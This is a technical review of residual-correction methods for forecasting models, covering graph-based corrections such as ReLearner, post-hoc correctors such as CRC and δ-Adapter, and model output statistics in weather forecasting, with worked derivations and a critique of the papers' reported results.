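Ma, Wang and colleagues, in *BiST* (2025), designed a complete forecasting model on this plan. A forward process, built only from feed-forward layers, produces a base forecast. A backward process then compares an internal representation of the input with one of the label, smooths the difference over the graph and converts it into a correction, which BiST adds to the base forecast. The paper compares BiST with 26 other models on 13 datasets, including one with ten thousand nodes and one that spans 20 years. BiST improved accuracy by 8.13% over the best existing models, with 1.86% of the training time and 7.36% of the memory.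 Those figures describe the model as a whole, so they don't show how much the correction contributes.

ReLearner, by largely the same group, turns the correction into a module that fits onto existing backbones, so each backbone can be compared with and without it. Ma and colleagues justify the module with a theorem about how the labels at neighbouring nodes provide information about each other.

### What other nodes' labels reveal

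The theorem treats all readings, past and future, as one Gaussian Markov random field. This is a joint normal distribution in which each value depends directly on only some of the others. Measure every reading as a deviation from its average. Let T_u be the full series at node u, past and future, and let T_t be the readings at all nodes at step t. The probability density is proportional to e^(−Φ), where

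Φ = ½ Σ_u T_uᵀ W T_u + ½ Σ_t θ_t T_tᵀ (I − S) T_t.

Here S is the normalised adjacency matrix and I is the identity matrix. The matrix W describes how readings at the same node relate over time. The positive number θ_t describes how much linked nodes resemble each other at step t.

To find the expected labels at one future step, only the terms of Φ that contain those labels matter. Let w be the diagonal entry of W for that step, and let b_u be a weighted sum of node u's past readings, with weights that come from W. Like the paper, this derivation ignores direct links between different future steps, and it assumes that no node links to itself. A normal distribution peaks at its mean, so the expected labels ŷ minimise Φ. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every node,

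(1 + α) ŷ_u − α Σ_v S_uv ŷ_v = b_u, with α = θ/w.

Solving these equations together gives

ŷ = (1 − γ)(b + γSb + γ²S²b + …), with γ = α/(1 + α).

This is a simple model of an ordinary forecaster. The sum b summarises each node's own history, as a temporal module does, and repeated multiplication by S mixes in information from the node's neighbours, as a spatial module does.

Now suppose that the labels at all the other nodes are known. Only y_u is still free, and its expected value y*_u satisfies the same equation with true labels in place of the neighbours' forecasts:

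(1 + α) y*_u − α Σ_v S_uv y_v = b_u.

Subtracting the first equation from this one and dividing by 1 + α gives the theorem:

E[y_u | X, other labels] = ŷ_u + γ Σ_{v≠u} S_uv (y_v − ŷ_v).

The best forecast for a node is its base forecast plus a weighted sum of the residuals at its neighbours. (The paper's version divides the sum by a further 1 + α, apparently through an algebra slip. ReLearner learns this scale from data, so the slip does no harm.)

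If two sensors are linked only to each other, with S = 1 and α = 1, then γ is 0.5. Suppose the base forecast is 100 at both. If the second sensor reads 140, its residual is +40, and the expected value at the first rises to 120. In this model the two residuals have a correlation of 0.5, so knowing one removes 25% of the squared error at the other.

The theorem allows only positive links, because θ is positive. For the two sensors that diverge to 140 and 60, a positive link would move the first forecast in the wrong direction.

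### Graph regression with observed labels

Jia and Benson published the formula six years earlier in *Residual Correlation in Graph Neural Network Regression* (2020), which Ma and colleagues do not cite. Jia and Benson wanted to fill in missing labels on a graph when some labels are available. A typical case is estimating the election result in every US county from demographic data and the results in some counties.

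An ordinary graph network predicts each county from its own features and those of its neighbours. If the network is 10 points too low in one county, it is often too low next door as well, but the network makes no use of this. Jia and Benson model the residuals as jointly normal with precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix)

Γ = β(I − αS),

where β sets the overall size of the residuals and α, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly neighbours' residuals agree. With L for the labelled nodes, U for the unlabelled ones and r_L for the known residuals, the corrected prediction is

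ŷ_U − Γ_UU⁻¹ Γ_UL r_L.

When only one node lacks a label, this becomes ŷ_u + α Σ_v S_uv r_v, which is the ReLearner theorem with α in place of γ.

Over ten random seeds, the correction raised R² for the election data from 0.51 to 0.69. Two of the ten datasets are road networks, where the task is to predict the traffic flow in a lane from its length, capacity and speed limit. R² rose from 0.76 to 0.82 in Anaheim (standard deviation 0.03 across seeds) and from 0.68 to 0.71 in Chicago (standard deviation 0.04). In Anaheim, the learned α was 0.95 for lanes that follow one another and 0.17 for other lanes at the same junction. The higher α makes sense because a car can drive straight from one lane into the next.

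Assuming the wrong sign for α can lower accuracy. In a simulated grid where neighbours tend to have opposite labels, a simpler version of the method that assumes positive correlation lowered accuracy from 47% to 30%. The full method learned an α of −0.93 and reached 77%.

All these gains depend on observed labels. Jia and Benson also trained a model on 2012 county data and applied it to 2016. With 10% of the 2016 unemployment figures available, the corrected model had an R² of 0.65 on the remaining counties, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary network trained on 60% of the 2016 figures. With no 2016 labels, the corrected and uncorrected models were equally accurate. A forecaster never has labels for the target period, because those values have not yet occurred at any node.

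More generally, *A Unifying Generative Model for Graph Learning Algorithms* (2021) derives three methods as conditional expectations under one model of the data: a simplified graph convolution, label propagation (which spreads known labels along the links), and a combination of the two. Which method applies therefore depends on the available data, and label propagation needs some known labels.

### How ReLearner computes its correction

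ReLearner splits a backbone into an encoder, a core that does the spatial and temporal processing, and a decoder. It then makes a forecast in seven steps:

1. The encoder turns the input window into an internal representation, Z_e.
2. The core turns Z_e into Z_h, which Ma and colleagues call the label representation.
3. The decoder turns Z_h into the base forecast.
4. A small network converts Z_h to the same format as Z_e, and ReLearner subtracts the result from Z_e.
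5. The difference passes through the same core again, which gives Z_res.
6. ReLearner smooths Z_res over the graph, so that each node's representation takes in those of related nodes.
7. A second small network decodes the smoothed result into a correction, which ReLearner adds to the base forecast.

The "residual" in steps 4 to 6 is a difference between internal representations, not the label minus the forecast.

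Each smoothing layer in step 6 multiplies Z_res by

τ(I + (1/K) Σ_i α_i K_i),

where K_1, …, K_K are graphs. The graphs may come from road distances, from movement along the roads in both directions, from trainable embeddings of the nodes, or from an attention layer applied to the current data. Every node has its own τ, between 0 and 1, and its own α for each graph, between −1 and 1. ReLearner can therefore learn negative links, unlike the theorem.

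The second pass reuses the core's weights. ReLearner adds 116,000 weights to STGCN, raising the total from 508,000 to 624,000, and the same number to STID, which nearly doubles from 128,000 to 244,000. Running the core twice slows training. On LargeST-SD, the set of 716 San Diego sensors, an epoch takes 148 seconds instead of 90 for STGCN, and 12 instead of 7 for STID.

Training can start from scratch or from a pretrained backbone. The loss is the MAE of the final forecast. This loss does not force the base forecast to be good on its own or the correction to match the base forecast's error, since a base forecast of 90 with a correction of +10 has the same loss as one of 110 with a correction of −10.

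### The gap between the theorem and the algorithm

The theorem requires the true future labels at the other nodes, but the algorithm takes only past data as input, and its pseudocode includes the comment "No label required". The proof uses the difference between a neighbour's forecast and its label, y_v. To reconcile the theorem with the algorithm, Ma and colleagues replace y_v with its expectation, E[y_v], when they define the residual. They then argue that this residual is a difference between the features of the input and those of the label.

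This substitution removes the information that made the theorem useful. Given the inputs alone, each neighbour's residual y_v − ŷ_v has an expected value of zero, because ŷ_v is E[y_v|X]. Averaging the theorem's forecast over the unknown labels therefore gives the uncorrected base forecast ŷ_u.

Replacing the label with its long-run average does worse than that. Suppose the second of the two linked sensors averages 100 and its base forecast is 120. The substituted residual is 100 − 120 = −20, so the formula lowers the forecast at the first sensor by 10. Under the theorem's assumptions, the first sensor's forecast was already the best available, so lowering it by 10 adds 10² = 100 to its expected squared error.

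ReLearner learns its own correction from Z_e and Z_h rather than applying the formula literally. Z_h, like Z_e, is computed from the input window. It is called the "label representation" in the hope that training will bring it close to a representation of the labels, but the same could be hoped of the last hidden layer of any forecaster. Labels influence ReLearner only through the training loss, as in ordinary supervised training.

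With its parameters fixed, ReLearner is therefore a deeper network that maps the input to a forecast, so the limit on input-only corrections applies to it. It can still improve a backbone that fits the archive poorly, or give a node information that the backbone did not use, such as the node's identity or recent readings at other nodes.

### Accuracy across 11 datasets

Ma and colleagues tested ReLearner with 14 backbones on ten traffic datasets and one air-quality dataset, KnowAir, which covers 184 monitoring stations in China. They did not run every backbone on every dataset, but the average MAE fell in all 75 combinations they report. The table shows some of these results, without and with ReLearner. AGCRN is a recurrent graph network that learns its own graph, and D²STGNN splits the traffic at each sensor into that sensor's own pattern and the traffic that spreads from other sensors.

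| Backbone | PEMS03 | PEMS08 | METR-LA | KnowAir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 21.33 → 16.21 | 21.31 → 16.27 | 3.55 → 3.27 | 20.88 → 20.63 |
| STGCN | 17.47 → 16.74 | 15.69 → 15.07 | 3.11 → 3.03 | not tested |
| STID | 15.36 → 15.08 | 14.21 → 13.80 | 3.22 → 3.06 | 17.50 → 17.47 |
| AGCRN | 16.06 → 15.27 | 15.59 → 15.15 | 3.15 → 3.14 | 19.83 → 19.61 |
| STAEformer | 15.45 → 15.13 | 13.59 → 13.36 | 3.02 → 2.99 | 18.28 → 17.56 |
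| D²STGNN | 14.62 → 14.51 | 14.36 → 13.77 | 3.01 → 2.94 | not tested |

Most reductions are between 1% and 5%. On KnowAir, STID's MAE hardly changed, but its pollution warnings improved. It correctly predicted 92.1% of readings above 75 micrograms per cubic metre, up from 88.8%, and 15.3% of its warnings were false alarms, down from 15.9%.

The paper doesn't report variation across random seeds. A change from 3.15 to 3.14 could easily be chance, and so could many of the other small gains individually. Chance alone is unlikely to produce 75 reductions in a row, but tuning may have contributed, because the backbones kept their original settings while ReLearner had additional ones to choose, such as the type of graph and the number of smoothing layers.

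Some of the stated percentages do not match the errors beside them, so the errors are a safer guide. For BigST, a model built for large networks, the paper reports an average MAE reduction of 17.36% on LargeST-GBA, which covers 2,352 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the errors at 3, 6 and 12 steps fell by only 5.0%, 5.0% and 7.3%, so an average of 17.36% would require reductions of about 21% at the other nine steps. The paper's conclusion still quotes 17.36% as the largest gain. The mismatch runs the other way for DGCRN, another recurrent graph network, which has a stated gain of 1.14% on LargeST-SD although its errors at the same three horizons fell by 3.5%, 15.5% and 12.3%. STGCN's stated gain of 10.05% on PEMS07 fits the errors listed for a different dataset, PEMS3-Stream, which suggests that some columns were mixed up.

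LargeST is split by time, with training data from roughly January to early August 2019 and test data from late October to December. Such tests include some seasonal change, but they can't show whether the correction still works when the data change between years.

### Where the gains come from

A larger model trained for longer might improve without any correction. To test this, Ma and colleagues stacked two copies of a backbone and doubled both the maximum number of training epochs and how long training could continue without progress. These are the results on LargeST-SD.

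| Model | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| STID | 18.00 | 30.75 |
| STID, stacked and trained longer | 17.94 | 30.43 |
| STID with ReLearner | 17.08 | 28.92 |
| D²STGNN | 17.44 | 29.58 |
| D²STGNN, stacked and trained longer | 17.68 | 31.04 |
| D²STGNN with ReLearner | 17.19 | 28.53 |

Size and training time clearly don't explain STID's 5.1% gain. But STID forecasts each sensor from that sensor's own window, as does a stack of two STIDs, whereas ReLearner's smoothing step adds data from the other sensors. D²STGNN already used data from other sensors, and its MAE fell by only 1.4% with ReLearner.

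The LSTM results support the same conclusion. The LSTM had neither a graph nor node embeddings, and its MAE on PEMS03 fell by 24%, making it more accurate than plain STGCN. On LargeST-SD, its error fell by 8% at three steps ahead and by 29% at twelve, where a sensor's own recent readings are least informative.

The choice of graph made a large difference, as the MAE on LargeST-SD shows.

| Graph used for smoothing | STID | STGCN |
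|---|---|---|
| No ReLearner | 18.00 | 19.53 |
| One-directional, fixed | 17.63 | 19.04 |
| Two-directional, fixed | 17.40 | 18.85 |
| Learned from node embeddings | 17.12 | 18.56 |
| Computed by attention from current data | 17.99 | 19.30 |

STID does not improve with the attention graph, even though ReLearner still subtracts the two representations and runs the core a second time. Either those steps contribute little to STID, or the attention graph does enough harm to cancel their benefit. The most successful graph is also the one with a trainable embedding for every node, which the model can use to identify each sensor. In another test, ReLearner attached to STID without STID's own embeddings did slightly better than ordinary STID on moderate rises in traffic, with an MAE of 14.03 against 14.82. Using ReLearner and STID's embeddings together reduced the error to 12.04. So ReLearner seems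 able to replace node embeddings, at least partly.

Ma and colleagues also found large errors without smoothing layers, and the best number of layers was two for STID and three for STGCN. They take this as proof that label information is valuable, but it is at least as good evidence that combining data from different sensors helps.

The air quality results fit this explanation less well. The LSTM gained only 1.2% on KnowAir, while two models that already used a graph, GC-LSTM and PM2.5-GNN, gained 6.8% and 6.4%. GC-LSTM was initially no more accurate than the LSTM, so its original graph may have been poor, but this is a guess.

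A more direct test would keep the second pass and the smoothing but feed the core Z_e in step 5 without subtracting anything from it. If the gains stayed the same, the input-label difference would not be their source.

### Samples with large changes

The largest reported gains are on samples where traffic changed sharply from input to label. On LargeST-SD, STID's MAE fell from 27.06 to 20.55 where traffic rose by more than 75%. On pairs of sensors with similar inputs and different labels, or different inputs and similar labels, STID's MAE fell from 25.78 to 23.06. D²STGNN's MAE fell less than STID's on the sharp rises, from 21.09 to 20.31, but more on the sensor pairs, from 24.31 to 21.09.

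Because of the forecaster's dilemma, these gains could partly reflect exaggerated forecasts. They also do not show that ReLearner can predict abrupt changes, since the samples include ordinary rush hours, which a model would also forecast well if it had learned the daily cycle better.

The results for drops are hard to reconcile with the overall gain. STID's MAE fell by 12.3 vehicles where traffic dropped by 25% to 50%, by 11.8 where it dropped by 50% to 75%, and by 10.4 for larger drops. Over the whole test set it fell by only 0.92. If these drops made up more than about 9% of the samples, ReLearner must have made other forecasts worse, because the improvement on drops alone would exceed the entire gain. The share seems likely to be higher than 9%, since traffic on most roads probably falls by a quarter or more between two three-hour stretches every evening. Either ReLearner did make other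 forecasts worse, or the drops were selected more narrowly than the description suggests. The number of samples in each group would be enough to tell which.

STAEformer is a partial exception. For rises of 50% to 75%, its MAE increased slightly with ReLearner, from 15.26 to 15.59.

### Residual boosting inside the network

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepBooTS*, also build residuals into the network, but they argue from the variance of its predictions. The model is a chain of blocks with two streams. In the input stream, each block subtracts the part of the input that it has processed and passes on the remainder. In the output stream, each block turns the part it processed into a contribution to the forecast. Each new contribution has the running result subtracted from it, so with three blocks the forecast is

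O₃ − (O₂ − O₁) = O₃ − O₂ + O₁.

A learned gate scales both streams between blocks.

The idea comes from boosting, which fits one simple model, fits a second to the errors of the first, and adds the two. But DeepBooTS trains all its blocks together on the final forecast, so no block has to match the error of the blocks before it. When it makes a forecast, its corrections depend only on the input window, as ReLearner's do, and not on past errors.

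Liang and colleagues start their theoretical argument by splitting the expected squared error into variance, squared bias and noise. Variance here means how much the forecast for one input would vary if the model were trained on different samples. They show that an average of several predictors has the same bias as each of them and no more variance. They also use an exact identity: the squared error of a weighted average equals the average squared error of its members minus their average squared distance from the combined forecast. If two members predict 90 and 130 and the true value is 100, their mean squared error is 500. Their combined forecast is 110 and their mean squared distance from it is 400, so its squared error is 500 − 400 = 100.

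They conclude that lower variance protects against concept drift, but they hold the bias fixed, and a change in the relation between inputs and labels mainly affects the bias. Suppose an input window used to precede 100 vehicles and now precedes 140. Ten independent models each predict 100 on average, with a variance of 25. Averaging their predictions reduces the variance to 2.5, so the expected squared error, ignoring noise, falls only from 1,625 to 1,602.5. The other 1,600 is the squared bias caused by the change, which averaging does not reduce. Averaging should help more under covariate shift, because separately trained models often disagree most about unfamiliar inputs.

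The blocks of DeepBooTS are also not independent models, and subtracting them differs from averaging them. Liang and colleagues argue that subtraction cancels errors that the blocks share. A plain difference does this, but they also require the signed weights to sum to 1. If two unbiased predictors of the same value each have a variance of 100, and the correlation between them is 0.8, their average has a variance of 90, whereas weights of 2 and −1 give a variance of 180. Their experiments favour subtraction over addition, and it may still work well in practice because the blocks process different parts of the input and need not all predict the same thing, but the theorem would not then explain the benefit.

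Liang and colleagues also treat it as a sign of drift when validation errors rise early in training while training errors fall. However, ordinary overfitting produces the same curves even when the relation between inputs and labels never changes.

They report an average improvement of 15.8% over recent models. The next table compares the standardised MSE of two versions with different input window lengths to that of the best competing model on each dataset.

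| Data | DeepBooTS, 336 steps | DeepBooTS, 96 steps | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers (ETT) | 0.346 | 0.362 | 0.365 (TimeXer) |
| Traffic | 0.373 | 0.406 | 0.428 (iTransformer) |
| Electricity | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.171 (TimeXer) |
| Weather | 0.227 | 0.245 | 0.240 (TimeMixer) |
| Solar power | 0.197 | 0.227 | 0.216 (TimeMixer) |
| PEMS traffic sensors | 0.075 | 0.109 | 0.113 (iTransformer) |

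With 96 steps, DeepBooTS was ahead by 1% to 5% on four datasets and behind on two. On single series, it had a lower error than Periodformer, the strongest competitor, on five of eight datasets, but its error on exchange rates was 22% higher.

The longer-window version is ahead on all six datasets in the table. On the PEMS sensors, lengthening the window from 96 to 336 steps cut the squared error by 31%, while the 96-step version beat iTransformer by less than 4%. At five-minute intervals, 96 steps cover eight hours and 336 cover 28, so only the longer window includes the same time on the previous day.

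## Corrections fitted once on past errors

Users of a forecasting model can also add a correction after training. They run the frozen model on past data, store its residuals, fit a small model to predict them, and add the predicted residual to every later forecast. This suits models that users cannot retrain, such as those from commercial vendors or national weather services. The correction stays fixed after fitting, so it helps only while the errors keep the structure they had in the fitting data.

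### Which past errors to use

Errors on the backbone's training data are plentiful but tend to be smaller than errors on new data, because the backbone has adapted to those samples. Errors on held-out data have a realistic size but cover a shorter period. Kim and colleagues fitted the same small network to each kind of error, for two backbones and seven datasets. The table shows how the correction changed the mean squared error of 96-step forecasts on five of the datasets.

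| Data | DLinear, fitted on training errors | DLinear, fitted on held-out errors | PatchTST, fitted on training errors | PatchTST, fitted on held-out errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | −0.5% | +0.2% | −0.1% | +4.7% |
| ETTm2 | −0.9% | −7.5% | −0.4% | −5.8% |
| Weather | −4.9% | +5.2% | −1.4% | +4.0% |
| Electricity | −2.6% | −0.6% | −1.2% | +0.2% |
| Exchange rates | −10.0% | +83.7% | −7.4% | +85.1% |

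The version fitted on training errors reduced the error on all seven datasets with both backbones, and also with two pretrained forecasting models, but by less than 1% on the electricity-transformer (ETT) data. The version fitted on held-out errors reduced the error much more on ETTm2 but greatly increased it on exchange rates.

The damage probably occurs because exchange rates drift for months at a time. If a currency rises throughout the held-out period, the backbone's forecasts are too low and the corrector learns to raise them, which is wrong once the currency falls. The Weather dataset covers a single year, so its held-out period contains only a small part of the seasonal cycle. But there were also far more training errors than held-out errors, and the comparison does not separate the effect of having more errors from the effect of covering a longer period. Fitting the network on a piece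 of the training data as short as the held-out period would separate the two effects.

Kim and colleagues repeated the test on the day-ahead electricity demand forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European zones. The corrector fitted on held-out errors did the most harm where the operator's forecast was most accurate. It raised the squared error by 102% in Denmark, 55% in Italy, 39% in Croatia, 23% in Belgium and 3% in Portugal, but reduced it by 16% in Germany and 56% in Hungary. The corrector fitted on training errors was much safer. It reduced the error by 41% in Hungary and 25% in Germany, and its worst average result was a 1% increase in Denmark.

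An accurate forecast leaves little bias to correct, so estimation noise can easily outweigh the gain. The corrections in Denmark must have been large. If they were unrelated to the actual errors, they would have to be about as large as those errors to double the squared error.

### CRC and its validation test

One safeguard is to test a correction before using it. Xie, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting*, do this separately for each variable and each step of the horizon. Their method, CRC, works as follows:

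1. A small network summarises the recent values of each variable together with those of the five variables most correlated with it. CRC adds simple statistics, such as means, trends and the strength of cycles.
2. A ridge regression predicts the residual r from these features Z. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise ‖r − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖², where the second term keeps them small.
3. A second small network predicts what the regression leaves over. CRC filters out refinements that point in the wrong direction on held-out data, and limits the size of the rest.
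4. For each variable and horizon step, CRC compares three forecasts on the validation data: the backbone's own, the backbone plus the regression, and the backbone plus both corrections. It keeps the best one, but returns to the backbone if the gain is below a small margin.

For the Weather dataset's 21 variables and a 96-step horizon, this makes 2,016 separate choices. Each choice then applies to every later forecast, regardless of the input window.

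By construction, the chosen correction can't be worse than the backbone on the validation data, but it may still be worse on later data. ETTh1's usual four-month validation period contains only about 30 non-overlapping windows of 96 hours, so a useless correction can easily look good by chance. The test period also covers a different part of the year, from late October to late February rather than late June to late October.

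The next table shows how much CRC reduced the mean squared error, averaged over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. A negative number means the error rose.

| Data | DLinear | PatchTST | TimesNet | TimeXer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| ETTh2 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.1% |
| ETTm1 | 2.6% | 0.6% | 1.4% | −0.8% |
| ETTm2 | 4.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Weather | 10.1% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
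| Electricity | 17.3% | 13.1% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Traffic | 21.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 1.1% |

The largest gains probably come from information the forecasting model did not use. DLinear forecasts each road sensor from that sensor's history alone, whereas CRC also uses the sensors most correlated with it. TimeXer already combines variables, and CRC improved it by only 1.1% on Traffic. A test with DLinear on Electricity supports this explanation, since CRC reduced the error from 0.198 to 0.173 with other variables but only to 0.185 without them, so about half the gain depended on them. Even after a 21% improvement on Traffic, DLinear had a higher error (0.504) than uncorrected TimeXer (0.471).

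Xie and colleagues also measured the share of variable-and-step pairs for which a correction raises the test error. The table gives this share in brackets after the mean squared error.

| Setting | Backbone alone | Correction always applied | Regression with validation test | Full CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, DLinear, 96 steps | 0.396 | 0.467 (91.8%) | 0.394 (2.1%) | 0.378 (19.7%) |
| ETTh1, DLinear, 336 steps | 0.487 | 0.633 (89.4%) | 0.492 (2.9%) | 0.461 (20.3%) |
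| Weather, TimesNet, 96 steps | 0.169 | 0.180 (66.1%) | 0.163 (10.0%) | 0.141 (21.5%) |

The validation test clearly matters, since the correction made most forecasts worse without it. But full CRC still harmed about one pair in five, including some where the validation data had favoured a correction. The rate was lower on Electricity with DLinear, at 5%.

A correction can harm few pairs and still raise the average error. For 336-step forecasts on ETTh1, the regression with a validation test harmed only 2.9% of pairs but raised the average error by 0.9%. If harm was counted by squared error, the error on those pairs must have risen by at least 0.16 on average, or a third of the backbone's average error.

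The size of the gain on ETTh1 is also uncertain. For DLinear at 96 steps, the corrected error is 0.387 in the main results, a 2.2% improvement, but 0.379 in a separate test of the same setting, a 4.5% improvement. Both figures come from runs with three random seeds.

Xie and colleagues state that CRC depends on the validation period being representative of later conditions, and that a substantial shift may require refitting the correction. Their experiments do not measure how quickly the choices go out of date. One could measure this by freezing the choices, scoring each later month separately, and recording the share of approved corrections that still reduced the error.

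### Small adapters with a fixed limit

Liang and colleagues, in *The Forecast After the Forecast*, limit the size of the correction instead of testing each part of it. Their method, δ-Adapter, places one small network before the frozen forecaster F and another after it:

X̃ = X + δ·A_in(X), and Ỹ = F(X̃) + δ·A_out(F(X̃)).

The outputs of both networks lie between −1 and 1, so δ is the most that either can add to a single value. Liang and colleagues set δ to 0.1 for most datasets and 0.01 for the ETT data. They train both networks together on the final forecast error. Training the input network this way requires gradients that pass through F, so users who see only a model's forecasts could train the output network but not the input network.

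The limit also caps how much the correction can increase the error. If a forecast has a root mean squared error of ρ, changing each value by at most δ leaves an error between ρ − δ and ρ + δ. On ETTh1, iTransformer has a mean squared error of 0.454, so ρ is 0.674. With δ at 0.01, the output network could raise the mean squared error to 0.468 at most or lower it to 0.441 at best, about 3% either way. The limit protects much less when δ is 0.1. On Electricity, where iTransformer's mean squared error is 0.190, the output network could then raise it by as much as 51%, to 0.287.

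Averaged over four horizons, the two networks together reduced iTransformer's mean squared error from 0.190 to 0.180 on Electricity, from 0.475 to 0.461 on Traffic, from 0.259 to 0.244 on Weather and from 0.383 to 0.316 on exchange rates. On ETTh1, the error fell only from 0.454 to 0.449.

Some of the larger gains cannot be right as stated. For Sundial, a pretrained forecasting model, the output network alone reportedly reduces the error on ETTm2 from 0.348 to 0.254. If δ limits each correction to 0.01 in standardised units, the error cannot fall below 0.336, so δ must have been larger or the units different. The claimed reductions of 89% and 96% for Sundial on Weather probably come from a copying error, since the uncorrected errors in that row are identical to those for Electricity.

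Liang and colleagues also compared adapters fitted once with adapters that continued to learn during the test. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Data | Backbone | Frozen | Whole backbone fine-tuned | Adapters fitted once | Adapters that keep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | DistPred | 0.1710 | 0.1715 | 0.1602 | 0.1560 |
| Weather | iTransformer | 0.1731 | 0.1724 | 0.1609 | 0.1609 |
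| Traffic | DistPred | 0.4229 | 0.4229 | 0.4028 | 0.4029 |
| Traffic | iTransformer | 0.4437 | 0.4411 | 0.4202 | 0.4202 |
| Electricity | DistPred | 0.1546 | 0.1546 | 0.1436 | 0.1432 |
| Electricity | iTransformer | 0.1655 | 0.1646 | 0.1527 | 0.1515 |

In five of the six cases, adapters fitted once achieved more than 90% of the gain from adapters that kept learning. Most of the errors they corrected were therefore already present in the training data, which points to misfit more than to a change after training. Fine-tuning the whole backbone hardly helped, so the adapters probably added a kind of flexibility that the backbone lacked.

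### UEC-STD and a test with older errors

In *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) correct errors that build up when a model uses its own forecasts as inputs. Their backbone models forecast 96 steps at a time, feeding each forecast back in to produce the next, until they reach as many as 720 steps. Reusing forecasts this way raised TimeMixer's error on the ETTh1 dataset by up to 28.8% compared with feeding it the true values.

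The corrector UEC-STD learns from errors on the validation data. It splits each forecast into a moving average and the remaining fluctuations, predicts a correction for each, and adds the sum of the corrections, multiplied by a strength β between 0 and 1, to the original forecast. Across three backbones, it reduced the mean squared error by an average of 2.3% on seven common datasets and 10.1% on three others. But TimeMixer's error on exchange rates rose from 0.388 to 0.421, and iTransformer's on ETTm1 rose from 0.398 to 0.414.

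The choice of β had a large effect. With the backbone TimesNet on ETTh1, choosing β on validation data alone raised the error from an uncorrected 0.472 to 0.505, while choosing it on a mixture of validation and training data lowered the error to 0.450. The backbone already fits the training data well, so including those samples favours a weaker correction. CRC makes its choices on validation data alone, so it may over-correct in the same way.

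The type of corrector also mattered. Nguyen and colleagues used XGBoost, which sums the predictions of many decision trees, as a corrector. It reduced the error on ETTm1 by 9.5% but doubled the error on daily counts of US births, where UEC-STD reduced it by 21%.

To test the method under shift, the corrector was fitted on errors from a period between two stretches of training data, well before the test period. With two backbones, the gains were 1.5% and 1.9% on ETTh1, and 1.3% for both on Weather. In the ordinary test, the average gains were 2.1% and 2.6%. Older errors were still useful, though apparently less so on Weather. Most of these results come from single runs, and the test does not show how much the relation between inputs and labels had changed between the two periods.

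### Model output statistics

Weather services have used corrections that are fitted once for more than half a century. A numerical weather model calculates conditions on a grid and misses local features such as a valley that traps cold air. Model output statistics (MOS) correct for this by relating past observations at a station to the model's forecasts for the same times. NOAA's *What is MOS?* traces the definition to a 1972 paper by Glahn and Lowry, and lists earlier observations, geographic data and climatic data as further inputs.

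The first model output statistics (MOS) product for the whole contiguous United States forecast the probability of precipitation. According to Dallavalle (2020), it replaced a subjective forecast by meteorologists in January 1972. *The use of model output statistics (MOS) to estimate daily maximum temperatures* (Annett, Glahn and Lowry, 1972) related each day's highest temperature to the output of two weather models. *Are Model Output Statistics Still Needed?* (Neilley and Hanson) describes linear regression with several inputs as the most common MOS technique. Course notes from the University of Maryland call MOS the "gold standard" for correcting weather models, but only under ideal circumstances.

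With a single input, MOS predicts the temperature as a + b·x, where x is the model's forecast. The best slope is

b = ρ·σ_T/σ_x,

where ρ is the correlation between forecast and observation, and σ_T and σ_x are their standard deviations. The intercept a removes the average bias. The slope also reflects how reliable the model is. Suppose both standard deviations are 5 °C and the model predicts a temperature 10 °C above its average. If ρ is 0.9, MOS forecasts 9 °C above the station's average. If ρ is 0.3, as it might be many days ahead, MOS forecasts only 3 °C above it.

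The equation therefore describes one weather model and can become wrong when a better one replaces it. Suppose the old model is 2 °C too cold on average and has a correlation of 0.6 with the observations, while the new one has no bias and a correlation of 0.9. All standard deviations are again 5 °C. These are the resulting mean squared errors.

| Weather model | No correction | Equation fitted to the old model | Equation fitted to the same model |
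|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 24.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| New | 5.0 | 8.4 | 4.75 |

Replacing the model reduces the error from 16.0 to 8.4 even if the old equation stays in use, but users would now do better without the correction. The old equation adds warmth that the new model does not need, and gives too little weight to the new model's more reliable forecasts. The shift here comes entirely from the change of model, since the weather has not changed.

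Weather services often replace their forecast models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used model versions 40r1 to 48r1 for the forecasts it issued between 2015 and 2023. The US weather service developed separate correction equations for its GFS and Eta models. A weather service can also run a new model on past dates to produce the forecasts needed to fit new equations, instead of waiting years for them to accumulate. Another approach, called perfect prog, relates local weather to the observed state of the atmosphere instead of to forecasts. Its equations remain valid when the model changes, but they do not remove the model's own bias.

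### Learned corrections of weather forecasts

Neural networks can correct whole maps at once. *How to systematically develop an effective AI-based bias correction model?* (2025) presents ReSA-ConvLSTM, a network trained to correct ECMWF forecasts to match ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model. It reduces the RMSE of air temperature, wind and sea-level pressure forecasts one to seven days ahead by up to 20%. According to the Institute of Atmospheric Physics' *Scientists develop spatiotemporal correlation-based deep learning framework for bias correction*, the 20% is the largest gain for temperature seven days ahead. A network trained on temperature needed only 20 minutes of further training to correct wind and pressure.

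The data run from 1981 to 2021, and the test years are 1981, 1991, 2001, 2011 and 2021. These years cover several climate conditions, but each is next to a year that was available for training and validation. The test therefore doesn't show how well the network corrects a long later period after training only on earlier years. A stricter test would train it on data up to, for example, 2001 and score it on each year from 2002 to 2021. If the gain shrank over those years, the results would show how quickly the correction becomes less effective.

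*NCEP office note 520* describes a similar network for temperature forecasts from the US GFS model. The network reduced the average RMSE relative to ERA5 by up to 0.35 °C and a cold bias by up to 0.8 °C. A network trained for one lead time also worked for the others. This suggests that much of the bias was common to all lead times and did not mainly build up as the forecast ran, perhaps because it came from how the model represents the land surface.

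### Climate models and biases that may change

Climate projections are the hardest case for a correction fitted once. Researchers fit it on recent decades and apply it to late-century conditions, for which no observations exist, so they can test only indirectly whether the bias stays constant.

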